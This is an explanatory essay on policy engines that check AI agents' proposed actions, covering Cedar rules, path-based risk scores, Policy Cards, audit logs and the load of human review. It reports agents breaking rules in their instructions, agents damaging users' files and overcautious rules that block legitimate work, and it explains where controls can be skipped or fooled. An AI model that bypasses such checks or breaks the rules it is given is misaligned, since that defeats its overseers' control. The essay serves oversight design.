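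Nobody can list in advance every path, or sequence of actions, that an agent might take. An agent preparing a quarterly report might take all its figures from a sales database one day and look up competitors' prices on the web the next, because the model's choices vary between runs and depend on what it has just read. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. With only ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 paths. A company can't test them all, but it can check each action just before it happens, as a broker's software checks an order before it reaches the exchange.

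### How a policy engine works

A *policy engine* is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against written rules. To pay a customer $400, for example, an insurer's agent first sends the engine a request that lists the actor, action, recipient and amount. The engine allows the payment, refuses it or refers it to a person, then logs the request, the rule that applied and the result. After a refusal, the agent can look for another way to do the task.

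The insurer could instead put the rule in the agent's written instructions, but the model may overlook or misread them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three sets of tasks with rules of this kind. When the rules were only in the instructions, the agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. On one set, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%, which is still far too high for an airline or a hospital.

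An engine offers reliable protection only if the agent can't bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish *voluntary* compliance, where the agent calls the engine but could skip the call, from *enforced* compliance, where every action has to pass through the engine. Like Knight Capital's unconnected limit, a rule that the agent can skip offers little protection. The company also has to decide what happens when the engine breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking every action, which is safe but stops all the agents at once.

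### One rule in plain words and in code

*OpenKedge* (2026), which describes a system for controlling changes that agents make to records, contains a good example of a short rule. An agent may not update a record if a person has changed it within the last hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. This protects a person's recent work from being overwritten. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, the rule could look like this:

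```
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"UpdateRecord",
  resource
)
when {
  context.secondsSinceHumanEdit <= 3600 &&
  context.trustScore.lessThan(decimal("0.8"))
};
```

The "principal" is whoever is acting, the "resource" is the record, and the "context" contains any other facts the engine needs. If a person edited the record 40 minutes ago and the agent's trust score is 0.7, Cedar denies the update. If the score is 0.85, this rule doesn't apply, but Cedar still denies the update unless another rule permits it. Cedar can only allow or deny, so OpenKedge marks certain rules to send the request to a person.

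An auditor who isn't a programmer can more or less read this rule, and she can test it with invented requests. The rule doesn't show how the trust score is calculated. That score is a proxy for the risk that the agent will make a mistake.

Cedar also evaluates each request separately, with no memory of earlier ones, which makes it awkward for rules about the order of actions (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, 2026). Another program has to track what happened earlier and supply it as context.

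### Rules about the path

The order matters because two harmless steps can add up to a violation. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four things:

probability of violation = π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. *P* is the agent's path so far, and *s* is the action it proposes. Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning facts that don't appear in any single agent's path, such as which confidential data other agents have seen. The result is a number from 0 to 1. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

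An ordinary access permission is a simple case of this function. It uses only the agent's identity and the action type, and returns 0 if the agent may take the action and 1 if not. Σ is necessary when agents work together. For example, a bank's advisory agent might read about a pending takeover and then give a task to an agent on the trading side. Both stay within their permissions, but together they may cross the barrier meant to separate the two departments.

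When several policies apply, the engine combines their results:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Policy results of 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The company chooses the values of *v* at which the engine allows, pauses or blocks the action. Kaptein and colleagues warn that low scores can accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two policies react to it.

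Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose product they use as an illustration. They acknowledge that its scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not probabilities. For a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of a violation, someone would need many recorded paths, each judged for whether the agent broke the rule. Not enough of those records exist yet.

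### A restricted file and an outside email

Suppose an investment bank's agent reads a restricted file about a takeover, summarises it, and drafts an email containing the summary to an outside address. Four common safeguards treat the email differently:

| Safeguard | What it examines | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction never to send deal information outside | Nothing, though it influences the model's choices | The agent probably won't send it, but nothing stops it if it tries |
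| Access permission | Whether this agent may read deal files and send email | It goes out if the agent has both permissions |
| Content filter | The text of the email | The filter stops it if it finds, say, an account number, but may miss a summary in fresh words |
| Path-based rule | What the agent read before trying to send | The engine blocks it or asks a person |

The engine can keep a running record of a few facts, such as the highest sensitivity of any file the agent has opened, instead of rereading the whole path each time. If the bank grades files from 0 to 5 and this one is a 4, a rule that Kaptein and colleagues suggest gives the email a score of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. With thresholds of 0.3 for a pause and 0.9 for a block, the engine would hold the email and ask a person. The agent can still write the draft, because drafting sends nothing outside the bank.

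If the agent's next email orders lunch from a caterer, it also scores 0.8, because the rule counts everything the agent has read, whether or not the agent used it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead records which documents the agent made from which others. The lunch order could then pass if the record showed that the agent wrote it without using the file. The monitor is designed to be cautious, so it treats a document as descended from everything that went into it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. When its record is incomplete, it returns "unknown" rather than assuming that the action is safe.

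The older safeguards are still useful. If the agent never needs to write to outsiders, removing its permission to do so is simpler and easier to check than any path-based rule.

### Policy Cards

In many companies, the rules for an agent are scattered across contracts, risk registers and process manuals. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes putting them in one file that both people and software can read. A card's ten sections cover, among other things, where the agent may operate, what it must log and how the company may change the card. Each action rule names an actor, an action, an object and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation. Any exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit.

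One of the examples is a card for a British bank's payments agent. Its main rules, slightly shortened, are:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed identity checks, there is no sanctions match, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, the amount is at most 2,000, and the customer has paid this payee before |
| Escalate | The risk score is at least 0.70, or the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000, or the customer's location doesn't match, or there is doubt about the device or the payee |
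| Deny | The customer hasn't passed identity checks, or there is a sanctions match, a suspected money-laundering account or a sign of tampering |

Because the conditions are explicit, a reader can check them for gaps and overlaps. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee fits none of the three rules, while a payment of 300 to a familiar payee from an unexpected location can fit both the first and the second. The published table contains only selected rules, so the full card may cover the payment of 500, but the payment of 300 needs an order of precedence between the two rules.

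Each card has a version number, and ordinary software can compare two versions line by line. If the bank raises its limit from 2,000 to 5,000, the comparison shows the change, and an auditor can ask who approved it and what payments followed. Citron had to reconstruct Colorado's changes from programmers' release notes.

A card also uses short codes to link its sections to outside requirements, including the EU's AI Act. A program called a validator checks that the codes are there, but not that the rules satisfy the law. The bank's card sets a 90-day retention period for logs, which the validator accepts because it is longer than the 14-day review cycle. If the agent counted as high-risk under the AI Act, the bank would have to keep the logs for at least six months.

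Mavračić gives examples but does not measure how well agents follow their cards. He leaves it to future work to translate cards into Cedar or into Rego, the language of another widely used engine, Open Policy Agent (OPA). In his design, either a separate gateway or the agent itself can apply the card. If only the agent applies it, compliance is voluntary in Kaptein's sense.

### Missing evidence and old decisions

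*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes an engine of the same name from the University of Klagenfurt. The engine sends any action that no rule covers to a person. When rules conflict, a refusal overrides a review and a review overrides a permission, whatever order the rules are in.

A rule can also require a specific type of evidence. For example, an agent may be allowed to read and summarise an internal document if it presents a current, signed policy reference. If the reference is missing, out of date or unsigned, the request goes to a person. Ten weaker documents can't replace a valid reference, and an agent can't get permission instead of a review by leaving something out. However, a statistical model scores the quality of each document, and that scoring can still be wrong.

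A person has to approve changes to a company's live software even when all the documents are in order. The documents can show that someone tested the change and planned how to undo it, but not that anyone has accepted responsibility for it.

Each log entry includes the evidence, the reasons for the decision and a fingerprint of the rules in force. If an auditor questions a decision from March, she can rerun the original request under the March rules, and the engine should reach the same result. She can then run it under today's rules to see whether later amendments would have changed the result. This gives her the reproducibility that Kroll and colleagues wanted, as long as the log is genuine.

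### What the tests found

Several groups have measured how much engines of this kind prevent and how much they interfere with useful work. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response.

| Test | Violations stopped | Useful work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: programming agent, 750 risky requests | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | People checked the flagged programs and passed 58 as harmless |
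| Wang and colleagues: household robot, 250 risky tasks | Completed hazardous tasks fell to zero | Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Hong and colleagues: three sets of business tasks | Fixed rules eliminated a large class of violations | Task completion stayed the same or improved |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues: 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law | No action wrongly allowed | 30 of 80 acceptable actions went to a person |
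| Hossain and colleagues: email, documents and purchasing | Harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent | A small loss of legitimate tasks |

Wang and colleagues say that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The higher figure seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw in question. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%.

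Results differ on whether enforced rules reduce useful work. The household robot failed about 7% of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. Hong and colleagues found no such loss, and suggest that the agent learns from a refusal what went wrong, so it tries a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

The strictest rules in these studies come from Mondl and colleagues, who work at Sondera, a company that makes such tools. They used language models to turn an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar. Hong's team had written fixed checks for 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl's team replayed recorded runs on ordinary tasks that had passed Hong's checks. The agent tried to change a record in 86 of these runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them. Mondl's team present this as evidence of better coverage, but they didn't measure whether the agents could still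 do their work. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before any change. These rules may be sensible, but an agent that wasn't built to follow them could hardly change anything. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to switch protection off when it is too restrictive.

Two people independently labelled all 150 legal cases and agreed every time. VeriWeave sent 30 actions to review that both labellers would have allowed. OPA and Cedar did the same with equivalent rules, so the problem was probably overcautious rules rather than a faulty engine. The language model Gemma 4 made only four mistakes, none of which allowed a forbidden action. This weakens the argument for fixed rules, although the model might answer differently next time. Only 70 of the cases called for a refusal or a review, so even with no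 mistakes among them, the true rate of wrong permissions could be about 4%.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested 60,000 invented cases and found no wrong permissions, but they had written both the rules and the answers used for scoring. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports another perfect score, 20 correct decisions out of 20, but cautions that its designers developed the scenarios together with the rules. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no wrongly rejected actions in 1,000 simulated trials, but warns that real deployments will have some.

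Delay is a much smaller problem. In tests by Wang's team, checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) gives an average of about 0.2 milliseconds for a simpler engine, and VeriWeave took about 10 milliseconds, including the log entry. Waiting for a person takes far longer than any of these checks.

### Duties that resist coding

Hong and colleagues found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements in their three sets of tasks, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a passenger has already taken a flight. The other 26% need judgement. Fixed rules could probably enforce a smaller share of the requirements in ordinary company policies, because the researchers chose tasks whose requirements were clear enough to verify. Of the 80 agent safety tests they reviewed, 85% had no requirements that clear.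 Some contained only an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

Programmers who have to code a vague duty usually replace it with something cruder. When Wang's team had a language model write the rules, it turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering a plant. Mondl's team tries to catch such errors by having a program check each rule for contradictions and a second language model judge whether the rule matches the original text. The program is reliable but doesn't test whether the rule keeps the policy's meaning, and the second model can misread the policy just as the first did.

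Some duties can be coded only in part. A rules engine can check that a person approved a loan refusal before it was sent, but not that the person's involvement was "meaningful", as British law requires.

### Correct rules and wrong facts

If a clerk grades the takeover file 1 instead of 4, the email scores 0.2 and goes out. A replay will produce the same score, so it won't reveal the mistake. An auditor could look for such errors with a blind check like the one for loan refusals, by having the bank's lawyers regrade a random sample of its supposedly harmless files.

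The engine may also get too little information. When an agent writes a program and runs it, the log may show one step even if the program opened 50 files. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such programs in a closed environment that reports each operation separately, but say that connecting this environment to a policy engine is an unsolved engineering problem.

### More requests than people can read

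Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if she has the time and information to judge them. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
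| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary linking the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help. The benefit of the summary over the full log is uncertain, since the margin of error runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

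A company with 200 agents that each ask for approval 20 times a day has 4,000 requests to answer daily. At 33 seconds each, that takes 37 hours, which is full-time work for nearly five people. If 1% of the requests were unsafe and the reviewers did as well as the volunteers, they would approve about 10 of the 40 unsafe requests and refuse about 560 legitimate ones. Reviewers would probably refuse fewer if unsafe requests were that rare, but they might also pay less attention.

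Many people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that these products mainly let users either approve actions themselves or leave approval to another language model, over which they may have little control.

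Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily reduce the burden on them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of the 140 rules that participants wrote settled a decision in advance. The other 114 required the agent to ask later. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran, users had approved 133.

A long run of approvals does not prove that a company can safely automate an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that reviewers may keep approving an action because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking unnecessary reviews, waiting times and each reviewer's workload. These figures would show whether a company has enough reviewers for the thresholds it has set, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them.

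### Who keeps the log

VeriWeave links its log entries in a chain. The fingerprint of each entry, *hᵢ*, depends on the entry itself, *Rᵢ*, and on the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *Rᵢ*)

*H* is a public function like the one in Kroll's sealed envelope. If someone alters an entry from March, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. But an operator that controls the whole log can alter the entry and recalculate all the fingerprints. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the latest fingerprint has to be signed or kept where the operator can't change it. A company that sent the latest fingerprint to its regulator every night could no longer rewrite earlier entries without being caught.

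Even then, the chain protects only what the engine recorded. To find actions missing from the record, an auditor needs outside records like the ones exchanges keep of trading. These could include a bank's records of payments it received or an outside mail server's records of messages that reached it.

Handing over the log is risky because it may contain the confidential files that the rules are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. Auditors could routinely see the decisions and the versions of the rules, but the contents of files and emails would be available only for investigating a particular incident.
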